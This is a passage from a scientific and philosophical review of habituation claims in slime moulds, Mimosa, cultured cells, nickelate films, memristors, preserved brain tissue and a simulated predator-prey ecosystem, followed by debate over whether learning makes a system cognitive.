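After the quinine has gone, the difference between front and rear returns to normal quickly. With the fitted values, any disturbance to that difference halves in about an hour and a quarter, while an excess that front and rear share takes about 31 hours to halve. The next day the mould therefore crosses plain agar at its usual speed but still has extra chemical throughout its body. If it meets quinine again, the faster breakdown removes more of the chemical at the front because there is more to remove. The pressure there rises less than before, and the mould slows down less.

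The equations are linear while the stimulus stays the same, but quinine changes their coefficients, so the theorem that linear systems cannot habituate does not apply. With seven parameters, the model fits the crossing times to within about 0.9 hours. It also weakly reproduces potentiation and subliminal accumulation, but not frequency sensitivity or long-term habituation. Stored quinine and a lingering internal chemical would both pass between moulds that fuse, so the transfer experiment cannot distinguish between them, but measuring the quinine inside trained moulds could.

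### *Mimosa* and the problem of fatigue

In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported habituation in *Mimosa*. They dropped potted plants about 15 centimetres onto a soft base, in series of 60 drops five seconds apart. The leaves folded at first but stayed open after repeated drops. Shaking the plants made the leaves fold again. Plants in dim light habituated more than plants in bright light. A month later, trained plants still reacted less to the drop.

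The psychologist Robert Biegler objected in 2018, in the same journal, that the experiment had not excluded fatigue. Gagliano and two colleagues published a reply, but the objection is good, because several seconds of shaking may be a stronger stimulus than a short drop. The finger in the earlier *Mimosa* experiment had the same problem.

Fatigue could also explain the effect of light. Gagliano and colleagues argue that a plant in dim light has more to gain from ignoring a harmless drop, because folding reduces the light it captures and it has less to spare. But a plant in dim light also has less energy and might tire sooner.

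Fatigue is very unlikely to explain a response that is still low after a month, but injury could, and so could changes in the leaves as they age. The trained plants therefore have to be compared with untrained plants of the same age. Evidence that the response later recovered would also have helped, because a response that stays low raises the same doubt as the gel strip that did not recover.

### Human cells in a dish

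The light-sensitive kidney cells' response declined and recovered within half a minute. Bonzanni and colleagues also gave the cells a second series of flashes after rests of different lengths. The second decline was not reliably faster than the first, so the cells did not show potentiation. Full recovery took the same time at all three flash rates, whereas the frequency hallmark predicts quicker recovery after rapid flashes.

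When the flashes slowed from two per second to one per second without a break, the response sometimes rose. The researchers call this sensitization and suggest that it and habituation are two aspects of the same process. The one-variable model explains the rise more simply. Its response settles at a higher level when pulses are further apart, so it rises when they slow down, without any increase in sensitivity.

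Blocking one group of the cells' own potassium channels made the decline slower but deeper, so those channels influence the decline but are not its only cause. The flashes also let ions into the cell, and a gradual change in the balance of ions could cause the rest of the decline, as in the invented gel.

A better-known result from human cells concerns the massed–spaced effect rather than habituation. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues reported the effect in two human cell lines, one from kidney and one from a tumour of nerve tissue. They had given the cells a gene for a light-producing enzyme, switched on by a pathway that nerve cells also use in forming memories. Four short, spaced pulses of a chemical that activates the pathway produced more light, and for longer, than a single continuous pulse. Blocking either of two proteins in the pathway removed the advantage.

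These cells were built to show the pathway's activity, and the experimenters measured how strongly a gene switched on, not a response that weakened with repetition, so the result does not add a case of habituation. It is good evidence that a signalling pathway can favour spaced input without a network of neurons. The simulated bacterial circuit with a single lingering activator behaves in much the same way.

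### Hallmarks in each system

The table lists what the experiments on each system support. "Long-term" means that some effect of training lasted for hours or more.

| System and stimulus | Shown | Tested but not shown, or disputed | Untested or no clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stentor coeruleus*, taps | Decline, recovery, intensity, quicker recovery after frequent taps, weak potentiation, long-term | Strong potentiation (good evidence, but it depends on fitted curves); fewer taps needed at one-minute than at three-minute intervals | Accumulation, specificity to a different kind of stimulus, dishabituation and its habituation |
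| *Physarum*, quinine or caffeine | Decline, recovery (partial for caffeine), specificity, long-term | None | Potentiation, frequency, intensity, accumulation, dishabituation and its habituation |
| *Physarum*, salt | Decline, recovery, long-term | Whether salt uptake makes the stimulus weaker | All others |
| *Mimosa*, drops | Decline, long-term | Full recovery, specificity | All others |
| Human kidney cells, light | Decline, recovery, deeper decline at higher frequency | Potentiation, quicker recovery after frequent flashes, intensity (opposite direction) | Accumulation, specificity, dishabituation and its habituation, long-term |

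## Habituation and sensitization in materials, circuits and simulations

Slime moulds that have absorbed salt hesitate less before crossing a salty bridge. Similarly, a crystal of samarium nickelate reacts less to hydrogen once it contains some. Zuo, Panda and colleagues (2017) called this habituation and compared the crystal with a slime mould in *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite*.

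Zuo and colleagues grew the nickelate as a thin film, laid platinum strips across it and kept it at 50 °C. They repeatedly exposed the film to a gas containing 5 per cent hydrogen for 30 minutes, then to air for 10 minutes. Platinum splits hydrogen into protons and electrons, which enter the film. The electrons get stuck on nickel atoms, so the film conducts less. In air, some of the hydrogen leaves and the conductance partly returns. The conductance changed less with each new exposure, which they attribute to hydrogen left over from earlier exposures.

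An example with invented numbers shows how little this requires. Suppose each exposure fills half of the film's free space, and each spell of air removes a fifth of the hydrogen it holds. Over the first four exposures, the film takes up 50, 30, 22 and 19 per cent of its capacity, while its total load at the end of each exposure rises from 50 to 70, 78 and 81 per cent. The film habituates if its response is defined as the change in conductance since the exposure began, but sensitizes if its response is defined as the departure from the original conductance.

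The experiment clearly shows only the first hallmark, decline. Zuo and colleagues deliberately brought back the hydrogen before the film had returned to its original state, so they did not test whether a rest restores the full response. They also used only one stimulus, so they could not test for specificity or dishabituation.

They also wrote a learning rule inspired by the crystal and tested it in a simulated network of nine neurons, which was shown handwritten 0s, then 1s, then 2s. With a standard rule, the network blurred the digits together. The new rule lets old connections decay, so the network forgot the 0s and learned the 2s. This kind of forgetting may be useful, but it is not habituation.

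### Devices that recover by themselves and devices that need help

Smart and colleagues point out that many devices recover only if the experimenter does more than stop the stimulus. For example, nickel oxide that has stopped responding to hydrogen needs a pulse of ozone to recover. In another experiment, which used electrical pulses, nickel oxide's resistance drifted back on its own once the pulses stopped. Whether recovery is spontaneous therefore depends on the stimulus as well as the material.

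Patel, Zama and colleagues (2026), in *Electromagnetic Radiation Stimulated Learning in Perovskite Nickelates*, exposed nickelate films to several kinds of radiation. Radio waves warmed a metallic film by about 3 °C. In repeated cycles, its resistance rose during exposure and returned fully to its starting value when the waves stopped. They describe this as short-term plasticity, but the film reset after each pulse, so earlier pulses did not affect its response to later ones. The radio-wave experiment would make a good negative control for the ultraviolet experiments because it uses the same material.

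Ultraviolet light raised the films' resistance, which stayed high after the light went off, probably because the light removes oxygen atoms from the crystal. Patel and colleagues report habituation, sensitization and spontaneous recovery "under controlled environments". But if the films need a particular gas around them to recover, withholding the light is not enough to restore them. The films also relax quickly at first and then ever more slowly, as glass does. A material with several relaxation rates might show the second half of the frequency hallmark, quicker recovery after frequent stimuli, which a single leaky variable cannot produce.

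Engineers sometimes prefer a device that does not recover. In work on an artificial nervous system for robots, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Their device has a layer of hafnium oxide and a layer of titanium oxide. The first voltage pulses drive oxygen out of the hafnium oxide, which widens a conducting thread. Further pulses push more oxygen into the titanium oxide, making it an insulator. In a series of 100 pulses, the conductance therefore rises for the first two and falls over the rest. Without the titanium oxide layer, the conductance only rises.

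The low conductance persists until somebody applies a reverse voltage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the device lacks spontaneous recovery, so it does not habituate under the definition used here, though they say that weak reverse pulses can imitate recovery. Their "sensitization" also differs from the usual meaning, because it occurs when a touch is paired with an electric shock, and so would need the controls for conditioning. These differences do not count against the device as engineering. A robot arm fitted with it ignored about 71 per cent of harmless touches, compared with only 0.2 per cent for simpler memristors, and responded to every shock that it identified as a threat.

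An organic memristor comes closer to the dual-process theory of Groves and Thompson. In *Long-Term Homeostatic Properties Complementary to Hebbian Rules in CuPc-Based Multifunctional Memristor*, the current gradually fell under pulses of 6 volts and rose under pulses of 8 volts or more. After the strong pulses, the response to 6 volts was higher than before. This fits the theory, but the weak and strong pulses are the same kind of stimulus, and heating could produce the same effect.

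Other device studies focus on conditioning. *Neuromimetic Circuits with Synaptic Devices based on Strongly Correlated Electron Systems* (2014) reports conditioning and sensitization in samarium nickelate devices, but habituation only in a simulation. In *Multifunctional synaptic learning and neuromorphic computing using crystalline TiOₓ/NiOₓ heterojunction-based memory devices* (2026), a "neutral" pulse produced about 1.5 milliamps before training and about 2 milliamps after repeated pairing with a stronger pulse. Memristors often conduct better after any strong pulse, so this increase would count as an association only if the same number of unpaired pulses left the current near 1.5 milliamps.

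### Preserved brain tissue

In *When Is the Brain Dead?*, Rouleau, Murugan and colleagues (2016) studied human brain tissue that had spent more than 20 years in a preservative of alcohol, formaldehyde and acetic acid. They pushed needle electrodes into slices of the tissue, dripped on glutamate, nicotine and other substances that act on living nerve cells, and measured the strength of tiny voltage fluctuations in several frequency bands. Some substances made the fluctuations stronger in some brain regions.

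They did not run a learning test, but they plotted their results in the order of the trials, which were spread over several weeks. The gamma-band response to glutamate weakened in later trials, with a correlation of −0.73 between trial order and strength. They call this "habituation" in the discussion, with the quotation marks. The decline appeared only when they selected the concentrations that had produced the largest responses, not when they pooled all of them.

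The control results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the slices changed over weeks of washing and injection. When the researchers dripped on plain water, the strength of another band, theta, also fell over the weeks, with a correlation of −0.62. The two declines were in different bands and may have different causes, but changes in the slices could produce both. The researchers did not rest the tissue and then test for recovery.

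The 2016 paper suggests that such tissue "could express some capacity for cognitive activation". Rouleau has since given a more modest account in Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with Nic Rouleau, part 1*, saying that the tissue has no physiological response and that its structure filters electrical signals much as an arrangement of conductors, insulators and capacitors would. If so, a block of gelatine soaked in the same preservative would be a natural control, though it would lack the tissue's layers.

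### Training an ecosystem

A simulation has no electrodes to corrode and no tissue to decay, and its equations are open to inspection. The ecosystem that Samanta and colleagues trained contains x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = r x (1 − (x + p y)/K)

dy/dt = s y (1 − (y + q x)/L)

Here r and s are growth rates, p measures how strongly predators limit prey, and q measures how strongly prey limit predators. These are the standard equations for two competing species, so despite the names, extra prey reduce the number of predators. Every run starts with 25 prey and 5 predators, and K and L are set so that the populations would stay at those numbers if undisturbed.

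A pulse briefly adds between 5 and 25 prey. The next follows after 350 to 700 simulation steps, each 0.1 time units long, so a run of 8,000 steps can fit roughly 11 to 22 pulses. The response is the time the prey take to return to within 5 per cent of their number before the pulse. Samanta and colleagues fitted a straight line to these recovery times. If the line fell by more than 0.01 time units per pulse, they classified the result as habituation, and if it rose by more than 0.01, as sensitization.

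The simulations covered about 220,000 combinations of the growth rates, competition coefficients, pulse sizes and intervals. Sensitization occurred in 65,944 of them (30.0 per cent) and habituation in 7,021 (3.2 per cent), while the rest were stable.

The threshold slope of 0.01 time units per pulse amounts to a 1 per cent change over ten pulses when recovery takes about 10 time units, not the 10 per cent that Samanta and colleagues report. That change of 0.1 time units is exactly one step of the simulation. If the recovery time lengthens by a single step halfway through a run of 13 pulses, the fitted slope is 0.0115 and the run is classified as sensitization. Most cases must be clearer than that, since the average slope was 0.12 among sensitizing settings and −0.08 among habituating ones. Samanta and colleagues also tested one example of each with random fluctuations of 5 per cent of the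 starting population, and both trends persisted.

Beyond the trend, the evidence for habituation is thin:

- Recovery: no run includes a rest followed by a test pulse, so the second necessary hallmark is untested.
- Specificity and dishabituation: every pulse adds prey, so there was no second kind of stimulus.
- Frequency: the interval between pulses had almost no influence on the verdict.
- Intensity: the result is the reverse of the hallmark. In the example they examined, habituation appeared only when a pulse exceeded about 80 per cent of the prey population, and it mostly grew stronger from there. Weak stimuli should habituate most.

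### One ecosystem, two verdicts

Samanta and colleagues also scored a second response, which they call magnitude. It is the difference between the prey population just before a pulse and the population after it has recovered. This differs from the size of the jump when the extra prey arrive, which the experimenter sets.

Of the 35,140 settings that showed a trend on both measures, 90.6 per cent sensitized in recovery time and habituated in magnitude, and 9.4 per cent habituated on both. Eight settings sensitized on both, and one habituated in recovery time but sensitized in magnitude. For most of these ecosystems, then, whether the response counts as habituation or sensitization depends on which measure is chosen.

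Samanta and colleagues interpret the split as a trade-off in which the ecosystem recovers more slowly but stays closer to its starting point. A simpler explanation, suggested by the nickelate film, is that the ecosystem contains a store that fills towards a limit. In any such store, the total load rises while each addition shrinks, as happened in the film. Calculating how fast an ecosystem returns to balance can show whether it contains such a store.

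### How long a disturbance lasts

Let u and v be small departures of prey and predators from 25 and 5. Near the balance point the equations reduce to

du/dt = −A(u + p v) and dv/dt = −B(v + q u),

where A = 25r/K and B = 5s/L. Such a pair has two rates of decay. They add up to A + B, and their product is AB(1 − pq). If pq is below 1, both rates are positive and every small disturbance dies away. If pq is above 1, one rate is negative, so some disturbances grow.

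The product pq measures how far a loss of predators sustains itself through its effect on the prey. In the paper's example of sensitization, p is 0.80 and q is 1.20. Removing one predator makes room for 0.80 more prey, and those prey in turn hold back 0.80 × 1.20 = 0.96 predators. The loss almost sustains itself, so the predators return very slowly.

For that example A is 1.21 and B is 0.093, which gives decay rates of about 1.30 and 0.0035 per time unit. The fast part of a disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in less than one time unit, while the slow part takes about 290. Pulses arrive every 600 steps, or 60 time units, so 81 per cent of the slow part remains at the next pulse.

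The same calculation for other examples in the paper gives:

| Example | p and q | pq | Slow part shrinks to 37% in | Left at the next pulse | Verdict on recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitizing | 0.80, 1.20 | 0.96 | 290 time units | 81% | Sensitization |
| Stable | 1.10, 0.80 | 0.88 | 71 | 49% | Stable |
| Habituating | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.72 | 34 | 36% | Habituation |
| Mouse gut bacteria | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.01 | 2 | Practically none | Stable |
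| Lynx and hare | 0.035, 0.010 | 0.0004 | 1 | Practically none | Stable |

In the sensitizing example, the slow imbalance therefore builds up. If each pulse adds 1 to it, its level just before successive pulses is 0, 0.81, 1.47, 2.01 and 2.45, and it is still rising when the run ends. The increase from one pulse to the next shrinks from 0.81 to 0.66, 0.54 and then 0.44. If recovery time follows the level and magnitude follows the increase, recovery time will sensitize while magnitude habituates, as happens in 90.6 per cent of the settings.

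This only sketches the likely cause. The approximation holds for small disturbances, but some pulses double the prey population. It also does not show whether a growing imbalance lengthens or shortens the recovery, and according to the table, the duration of the slow part alone does not determine the verdict.

It does explain why the last two rows showed no learning. Samanta and colleagues took three sets of values from published models, two for lynx and hare and one for gut bacteria. All three were necessarily stable, because any small disturbance disappears long before the next pulse. They say that these systems lie close to settings that produce learning, and that modest changes might be enough for them to learn. But they measure this closeness on a two-dimensional map that compresses six parameters. The coefficients would have to be 4 to 80 times larger to reach 0.80, the lowest value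 in the main sweep.

### Counting, or rounding

The main sweep also includes many ecosystems that start at an unstable equilibrium. The coefficients p and q each take six values from 0.80 to 1.30, and the equilibrium is unstable when their product is above 1, as it is in 21 of the 36 pairs. A few extra prey then reduce the predators, which makes room for more prey, and if nothing else intervenes, the predators die out.

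The paper's most surprising claim, "number learning", seems to rest partly on such settings. In 3.1 per cent of combinations, the recovery time stayed level, jumped by more than 3 per cent at a particular pulse and then stayed level again. Samanta and colleagues regard this as a primitive form of counting. The effect disappeared when they added noise of only 0.5 per cent.

A likely alternative explanation is rounding. Unless the program interpolates, a simulation that moves in steps of 0.1 can only report recovery times in multiples of 0.1, so a recovery time that lengthens smoothly will appear to stay constant and then jump. In one example the pulses are tiny, 1.706 or 1.504 prey, and the population counts as recovered once it is within 1.25 of its starting level. By the same approximation, recovery takes about 0.3 and 0.2 time units respectively. These are only three steps and two steps,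 so a change of one step alters the recovery time by a third or a half. Rerunning the simulation with steps of 0.01 would show whether the jumps remain.

That example also tests what the system counts. With only the larger pulses, the jump came at pulse 3, and with only the smaller ones, it came at pulse 10. When Samanta and colleagues gave the larger pulses first and switched to the smaller ones at pulse 7, the second jump still came at pulse 10. They conclude that earlier counting does not affect later counting. But a system that counted the smaller pulses would not have jumped until the tenth of them, at pulse 16. A jump at pulse 10 fits a system that has been drifting since the run began. Here pq is 1.1, and any small imbalance grows by about half between pulses.

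### Is slow drift a memory?

The balance between predators and prey counts as memory under the working definition, because a pulse changes it, the change outlasts the pulse, and later recovery times can depend on that change. Samanta and colleagues emphasize that they added no memory medium to the standard equations. They did not need one because the balance serves the same function as the capacitor's voltage in the habituating circuit.

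The researchers anticipate the objection that all this is ordinary dynamics. They accept that the jumps resemble a system crossing from one stable state to another, and that steady trends are common in repeatedly disturbed systems. But they reply that a physical description does not rule out learning, since learning in a brain can also be described as chemistry. They add that the language of learning is worth using because it suggests experiments that physicists would not otherwise try.

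The first part of this answer is right, and it applies equally to the crystal and the memristor. But a trend alone does not show learning, even in an animal. If it did, a slowly draining bath would count as learning because its level rises with each bucket someone pours in.

The second part is a good reason to run the missing tests, which would require only computing time. In the habituating example, a rest of about 100 time units should remove 95 per cent of the slow imbalance, and a test pulse would then show whether the original recovery time had returned. The sensitizing example would need a rest of about 870 time units, longer than the whole run of 800. Adding predators instead of prey would provide the second stimulus needed to test for specificity and dishabituation.

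## Whether learning makes a system cognitive

Suppose the simulated ecosystem passed all the missing tests. Some researchers would then call it cognitive, by an argument that reports on unconventional systems often leave unstated:

1. Habituation is a form of learning.
2. Anything that learns is cognitive.
3. This system habituates.
4. Therefore, this system is cognitive.

The conclusion follows only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. If "habituation" means a response that declines and recovers, the third premise is easy to prove, but the first is doubtful because a run-down torch battery also habituates in that sense. If the definition also excludes fatigue and sensory adaptation, the first premise is more plausible but the third is harder to prove. The meaning of "learning" can also shift, from any useful change that outlasts its cause to the richer kind of learning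 that psychologists study in rats and people.

The third premise is well supported for *Stentor*. The capacitor circuit meets only the formal definition of habituation, which does not require specificity. The premise is still unproven for the ecosystem. The other two premises are easier to judge if we grant that all three systems habituate.

### Does habituation have to be useful to count as learning?

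The behavioural definition requires learning to be adaptive, so habituation would count as learning only where ignoring the stimulus generally benefits the system. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives a precise account of what that benefit could be. A cell in a pond cannot detect danger directly. It receives jolts, which could come from a ripple or an attacking predator, and it has to respond to whatever caused them.

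In Gershman's model, each signal is the true level of disturbance plus random noise. The organism begins by expecting no disturbance, but with a lot of uncertainty, and revises this estimate with every signal according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Its response is the probability that the true level exceeds a danger threshold:

response = Φ((m − ψ) / σ)

Here m is the current estimate, σ is the uncertainty (a standard deviation), ψ is the threshold, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The cell only has to respond roughly as the formula prescribes, without calculating any of this.

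The table uses Gershman's threshold of 0.5 and noise variance of 0.3, and assumes for simplicity that the true level never changes.

| Signals so far | Estimate after signals of 0.2 | Uncertainty | Response to signals of 0.2 | Response to signals of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 24% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 10% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 4% | 95% |

With weak signals, the estimate rises slightly but the response falls, because the organism becomes more certain that the disturbance is below the threshold. With strong signals, it becomes more certain that the disturbance is above the threshold, so the response rises, which is sensitization. In the full model the true level drifts, so uncertainty grows again during a rest and the response recovers. In Gershman's simulations, habituation disappears if the level changes at random from moment to moment, because past signals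 then don't help predict the next one.

To apply this to the nickelate crystal, which reacts less to hydrogen once it contains some, we need a hidden state and a threshold. The hidden state could be the concentration of hydrogen in the surrounding gas, but the crystal has no threshold of its own. For *Stentor*, the threshold is the level of disturbance at which staying extended would do more harm than contracting and losing feeding time. The crystal loses nothing by conducting well or badly, so the experimenter would have to choose the threshold.

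The circuit is a closer match. Gershman notes that many versions of the model can do the filtering with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noise, which is essentially a leaky integrator. But this circuit's output falls no matter how strong the pulses are, whereas the filter's response rises when the signals are above the threshold. *Stentor* at least does not habituate to strong taps. An engineer could build a better circuit into a burglar alarm, so that it ignored passing lorries but not breaking glass. That alarm would have a real threshold, but the threshold would benefit the homeowner rather than the alarm.

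The ecosystem fits worst, because it habituated only to very strong pulses, whereas the filter habituates to weak ones.

Learning does not have to be useful in every case. Someone who has heard twenty false fire alarms may stay in bed for the twenty-first, which is real. They have learned to ignore the alarm, and this puts them in danger. A more reasonable condition is that the capacity to habituate usually benefits whatever has it. *Stentor* meets this condition, but the circuit and the ecosystem do not. Anyone who wants to include them can use the informational definition, which does not mention benefit, but must then show that these systems' changed states carry information.

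### Adams's demand for concepts

It is not obvious that everything that learns is cognitive. According to *The cognitive cell*, most comparative psychologists accept Shettleworth's definition of cognition, which includes learning but refers only to animals. Akagi (2018) points out in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* that researchers agree that learning is a topic for cognitive science but disagree about what cognition is. Their agreement about learning does not settle what cognition is, or whether every system that learns has it.

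Philosophers use "the mark of the cognitive" for a condition that all cognitive things meet and nothing else does. Fred Adams proposed a very demanding one in a 2018 critique of research on plants and bacteria. Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that Adams requires internal states with conceptual content, which are about something in the world and can be true or false.

Adams's example is a room that is getting warmer. Anyone who senses the rise in temperature also senses the rise in the average energy of the air molecules, because they are the same event. But a person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. For Adams, cognition requires states like this thought, which present an event in one way and not another. Plants that fold their leaves in the cold do not have such states, and Adams compares them to a garage door that stops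 when its sensor detects an object.

By this standard, *Stentor*, the circuit and the ecosystem are not cognitive. More habituation tests would not change that, since a response can decline without the system having a concept of anything.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, object that Adams assumes what is in dispute. Their example is *Lavatera cretica*, a mallow that turns its leaves overnight to face the coming sunrise and keeps doing so for several days without sunlight. Adams doubts that this is cognitive anticipation because the plant presumably has no representations of the future. But one of the main disagreements between theories of cognition is whether cognition needs representations. They add that requiring concepts might rule out cognition in every animal except humans.

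These are good objections to Adams, but they do not show that plants are cognitive. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also argue that plants are more flexible than garage doors. Pea plants, for example, grow more roots in soil where nutrients are increasing, even if other soil is richer at the time. But Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that some plant behaviour may come from simple rules, such as strong salt overriding the pull of gravity. Their evidence for learning consists largely of the *Mimosa* experiment, whose controls for fatigue are disputed, and the pea maze, which Markel later failed to replicate.

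Sims disputes Adams's claim to speak for cognitive science, because researchers in that field study plenty of behaviour that does not seem to involve concepts. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a high ball by running so that it keeps a steady position in view, without working out where it will land. Adams could reply that such research is not about cognition. But then Adams could no longer use the practice of cognitive scientists to support the mark, and would have to defend it some other way.

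Sims still agrees that cognition has to be about something, but treats this as a matter of degree, measured by how far into the future an internal state can guide behaviour. At the low end, the state concerns conditions the organism will soon need to seek or avoid. If Gershman is right about what habituation does, *Stentor*'s altered state could qualify. It bears on whether the next jolt will be harmful, and it can be wrong if that jolt comes from a predator. The voltage on the capacitor also affects what happens at the next pulse, but the outcome is neither good nor bad for the circuit.

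Another objection is that habituation is behaviour, while cognition is one of the causes of behaviour. Lee, in *What is cognitive about ‘plant cognition’?*, explains that this appeals to critics of plant cognition because if cognition were just a kind of behaviour, it could not also explain that behaviour. On this view, a response curve is at best indirect evidence of cognition, and the experimenter has to find out what produced it. This is a serious problem for the four-step argument, because fatigue, stored salt and a charged capacitor can all produce much the same curve.

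### Starting from biology instead

In *The biogenic approach to cognition*, Pamela Lyon (2006) favors a biogenic approach, which starts with the facts of biology and what cognition does for a living thing, then works up to humans. Most researchers take human cognition as the model and work down to simpler cases, an approach Lyon calls anthropogenic and rejects.

Sims describes two main forms of it. In one, cognition is the set of capacities an organism uses to keep variables such as its temperature and energy within liveable limits. Habituation could be one of these capacities because it saves *Stentor* from wasting time on harmless jolts. The other form comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that living is itself a process of cognition. If they are right, *Stentor* is cognitive because it is alive, whether or not it habituates.

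Basal cognition, the research programme that grew partly out of this approach, also emphasises biology. *Counting with Cilia* quotes a description of it as a toolkit for dealing with the environment "in the furtherance of existential goals". The circuit has no such goals. The ecosystem contains simulated organisms, but that does not mean the ecosystem as a whole has existential goals.

Other definitions in the same literature leave survival out. Baluška and Levin (2016), in *On Having No Head*, apply "cognition" to all the mechanisms that acquire, store, process and use information, "at any level of organization". Levin also helped train the ecosystem. Samanta and colleagues write that learning should be nearly ubiquitous, and they describe the ecosystem's properties as "proto-cognitive".

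Basal cognition therefore combines two different ideas of cognition. If cognition is what helps organisms stay alive, there is a reason to include *Stentor* and leave out the circuit. If it is any handling of information, by any system, the second premise is true almost by definition, but the conclusion then means little more than that the system's past affects its responses. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* reports a related complaint from sceptics, who see no conclusive evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists mean by the word.

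### Four criteria from fungi

Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, tries to avoid both extremes. Šekrst proposes four criteria for minimal cognition, meaning the simplest kind that still deserves the name:

- The system uses feedback to adjust its behaviour.
- It actively keeps its internal conditions within the limits it needs to survive.
- Its past interactions with the environment change its present structure or behaviour.
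- It can change over different timescales in ways that prepare it for the future.

The criteria are meant to exclude mere traces of past events. A bent branch shows that something once pushed it, but Šekrst does not count this as memory because the bend does not help the tree survive.

Some of the evidence comes from fungi. Fukasawa and colleagues let a wood-decaying fungus grow from one block of wood across soil to a second block, then moved the first block to fresh soil. New threads grew mainly from the side that had faced the second block. Šekrst acknowledges that this side may have carried more fragments able to regrow, and that no independent laboratory seems to have replicated the result, but argues that memory in a fungus consists of a lasting bias of this kind. In another experiment, researchers warmed 19 species of soil fungus to 35 °C and later to 40 °C. Eight grew better at 40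 °C than fungi that had not first been warmed to 35 °C.

*Stentor* clearly meets the second and third criteria. Jennings's observations of its relative *Stentor roeseli* support the first, because that cell tries a new reaction if the irritation continues. Whether *Stentor* meets the fourth depends on whether habituation prepares the cell for future jolts, as Gershman's model implies.

After each pulse, competition between the species in the model ecosystem pushes their numbers back towards the starting level. This resembles keeping a vital quantity within limits, but it also resembles a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. Šekrst draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who described systems that change how they respond when their usual response fails. The model ecosystem cannot do this, because Samanta and colleagues kept its growth and competition coefficients constant throughout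 each run.

The second criterion is the main one that excludes machines, and Šekrst's wording of it is a problem. Šekrst presents the framework as neutral about what a system is made of, but explains "active" regulation as something intrinsic to living systems. If that is part of the criterion, a non-living system fails before anyone tests it. Ashby's own account allowed for machines. Šekrst's judgement about a robot that monitored its battery and reorganised its behaviour whenever its usual way of recharging failed would show which version of the criterion is intended.

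### Why nobody can settle on a mark

The different marks give these verdicts, assuming that all three systems habituate:

| Mark of the cognitive | *Stentor* | Circuit | Simulated ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (Adams) | No | No | No |
| States directed at future conditions that matter to the organism (Sims) | Yes, if its altered state concerns coming jolts | No | No |
| Adaptive, flexible and anticipatory behaviour (Segundo-Ortin and Calvo) | Probably | No | No |
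| Capacities that serve survival (Lyon) | Yes | No | No |
| Handling information at any level (Baluška and Levin) | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
| Four criteria (Šekrst) | Probably | No | No |

Only the most demanding definition of cognition clearly excludes *Stentor*, and only the broadest might include the circuit and the ecosystem. But we can't choose a definition by counting how many agree about a system. Facchin argues in *Why can’t we say what cognition is* that there is currently no good way to choose one.

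Ordinary intuition cannot settle what counts as cognitive, partly because people disagree. In one Swiss survey, 44 per cent of people thought that robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent thought they were not. Everyday concepts also rarely have strict conditions. Most people think of birds as flying and singing, but an ostrich does neither. Even if everyone shared the same intuitive notion of cognition, it might be a poor guide for science. Alchemists, for example, found it natural to classify certain acids as kinds of water.

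Facchin argues that cognitive science cannot supply the mark either, because it has split into rival traditions. Some researchers regard cognition as the manipulation of symbols, others as the activity of a self-organising system that includes the body and its surroundings. Each tradition implies its own mark, and some of these marks contradict each other. A mark would help researchers decide which tradition to pursue, but they cannot get one without first choosing a tradition.

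More evidence may not resolve this circularity, since the two sides can often describe the same system with or without representations. Researchers within one tradition can also disagree. Two groups used active inference, a theory that organisms act to bring about the sensations they expect, but one limited cognition to a sophisticated ability to consider alternatives, while the other extended it to all living things.

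If Facchin is right, nobody can currently establish that everything that learns is cognitive, or that plants and bacteria are not cognitive, as Adams concludes. Facchin allows that a mark of the cognitive may be found later, because cognitive science may yet converge.

Facchin sets a high standard, though, by asking for a definition that classifies every possible case. Some philosophers instead treat cognition as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together. Facchin objects that a cluster leaves borderline cases. It does, but we could still use it to rule out a circuit that has hardly any of the properties. *Stentor* might be a borderline case, and then there would be no yes-or-no answer to whether it is cognitive.

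Lee suggests setting aside the yes-or-no question of whether a system is cognitive. Under this "piecemeal approach", researchers record which abilities associated with cognition a system has, how it produces them, and how closely they resemble the same abilities in animals. People who disagree about the word "cognitive" could still agree on this record. For *Stentor*, it would include habituation that depends on the strength of the taps and a change near the touch receptors. It would not include dishabituation, which nobody has tested.

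### When "cognitive" means only "worth studying"

If the entries contain all the facts, the word "cognitive" may add only prestige. Colaço (2023), in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, calls this worry the "Mere Honorific Conclusion", meaning that to call a system cognitive is to say only that it deserves investigation. Many sceptics already accept that plants and single cells do interesting things, but deny that this is a reason to call those things cognitive.

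Advocates often adopt a broad definition of cognition and then show that their system satisfies it. A sceptic who rejects the definition has no reason to change position. Colaço reports that Levin has been asked why the findings count as cognition rather than, say, "schmognition". Levin answers that using separate words would make it harder to explain all these systems together.

Colaço thinks this answer could work, but only if the unified explanation goes beyond resemblance. One mathematical model can fit very different things. The leaky integrator, for example, describes a circuit and a tiring muscle equally well. Colaço argues that to achieve unification, research on unconventional systems has to improve the explanation of human cognition, which everyone in the debate accepts as cognitive.

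Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain stores memories only in the connections between nerve cells or partly in molecules inside them. *Stentor* is a single cell, so whatever it retains must be inside that cell. An enzyme that probably helps it habituate also takes part in learning in nerve cells. That alone is weak evidence of a common process, since heart muscle also contains a form of the enzyme. But if the mechanism in *Stentor* led researchers to a form of storage inside human neurons, the word "cognitive" would connect two sets of findings that help explain each other.

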